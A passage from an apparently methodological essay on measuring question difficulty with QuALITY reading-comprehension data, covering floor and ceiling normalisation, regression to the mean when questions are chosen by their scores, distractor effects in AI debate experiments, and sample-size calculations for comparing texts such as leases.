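The choice of bounds matters a lot with real data too. If the ceiling for QuALITY's timed workers is 91.2%, N is 35% when the floor is blind guessing and 10% when it is the best question-only model. The human floor is probably in between. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges scored 88% after AI debates, and the floor was 60%. Debate closed 97% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the ceiling is the 89% that Pang and colleagues found for HARD questions, but 70% if the ceiling is 100%. Khan and colleagues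 expected a ceiling above 89% because they had kept only the questions that every untimed reader answered correctly.

### When the scores choose the questions

With five timed workers per question, a question that 60% of workers can answer has a 32% chance of being labelled HARD. These mistakes don't cancel out across the HARD questions, because a question is more likely to be labelled HARD if its five workers happened to do badly. A new set of workers will therefore tend to do better on the same questions. This regression to the mean happens even if neither the questions nor the workers' skills have changed.

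The table shows how large the effect could be in two imaginary datasets. In the first, every worker has a 48% chance of answering each question. In the second, half of the questions have a 30% chance of being answered and the other half have a 65% chance.

| | HARD, original workers | HARD, new workers | EASY, original workers | EASY, new workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions alike | 31% | 48% | 68% | 48% |
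| Two kinds of question | 26% | 38% | 72% | 59% |

In the first dataset, HARD and EASY questions seem to differ by 37 points, but the difference is entirely due to chance. In the second, the questions do differ, but the gap between HARD and EASY is more than twice as large in the original scores as it is for new workers. More than a fifth of the HARD questions are ones that 65% of workers can answer.

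A landlord could easily mistake this effect for progress. If the landlord tested 50 leases on five tenants each, redrafted the ten with the lowest scores, and tested those ten again on new tenants, the scores would probably rise even if the redrafting had achieved nothing. To find out whether it helped, the landlord would have to test the old and new versions of those ten leases on new tenants at the same time.

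Selecting questions by untimed accuracy has the opposite bias. If each untimed reader has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, three readers will all be right 51% of the time, and five readers 33% of the time. Some flawed questions therefore pass a filter that requires every reader to be right, especially in QuALITY's training set, where most questions had only three untimed readers. This may partly explain why debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues still doubted 13% of the official answers.

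Researchers who keep only questions with low timed scores and perfect untimed scores will favor questions on which the timed readers were unlucky and the untimed readers were lucky. Those scores will therefore exaggerate the effect of the time limit. Measuring that effect on the selected questions requires new readers for both conditions.

### Which distractors fool people

Regression to the mean is also relevant to the odd result about distractors in the single-turn debate experiment. Judges who had only the story were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong option had tempted only timed workers, and 62.5% when it had tempted only untimed readers. Parrish and colleagues counted an option as tempting to timed workers if at least three of the five chose it, and to untimed readers if more than half named it the best distractor.

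If three of five timed workers chose the same wrong option, at most two answered correctly, so every question in the first group was difficult for people under time pressure. The judges did worse on the second group, even though it could include questions that most timed workers had answered correctly.

Luck probably accounts for some of the result. If all five timed workers had guessed blindly, 31% of questions would still have had a wrong option with three or more votes. Such an option would be no more tempting than any other to new judges. But this kind of luck could only narrow the gap between the two groups, and wouldn't explain why the second group scored lower. The choice of the best distractor was also noisy. If three untimed readers had named distractors at random, at least two would still have agreed on 78% of questions.

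The snippets raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in the second group, from 62.5% to 72.3%, but by only about 4 points in the first, from 70.2% to 74.0%. This may be because distractors that tempt careful readers draw on real details of the story, so a judge needs one particular passage to reject them and would often miss it in 90 seconds without a snippet. If the second group's questions had simply been ambiguous, quotations from the story shouldn't have helped so much.

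If this is right, the untimed readers' opinions reflected the difficulty of extracting information better than the timed workers' mistakes did. This would be easy to check by recording which passages judges looked at before they answered.

### How many readers and questions

Five readers are far too few to compare two texts. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number of readers needed in each is approximately:

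n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies for the two texts. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. An experimenter needs 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 readers per text, to tell 40% from 60%, and about 390 to tell 45% from 55%. Detecting a difference as small as the one from snippets in the debate experiment, 68.0% against 73.3%, requires about 1,150.

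Comparing normalised scores takes even more readers. If the floor is 40% and the ceiling is 90%, normalised scores of 40% and 60% correspond to raw scores of 60% and 70%. Telling those apart takes about 350 readers per text, even if the experimenter knows both bounds exactly.

These figures assume that each reader answers one question and that all readers of a text get the same one. They are enough to compare how hard it is to answer one question from each text, but when comparing the texts more generally, the choice of questions adds further error. If accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two texts with ten questions each would have a margin of error of about 18 points, even with unlimited readers.

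More questions would reduce this error. If the texts are two versions of one lease, the experimenter can also ask the same questions about both, so that a hard question lowers both scores.
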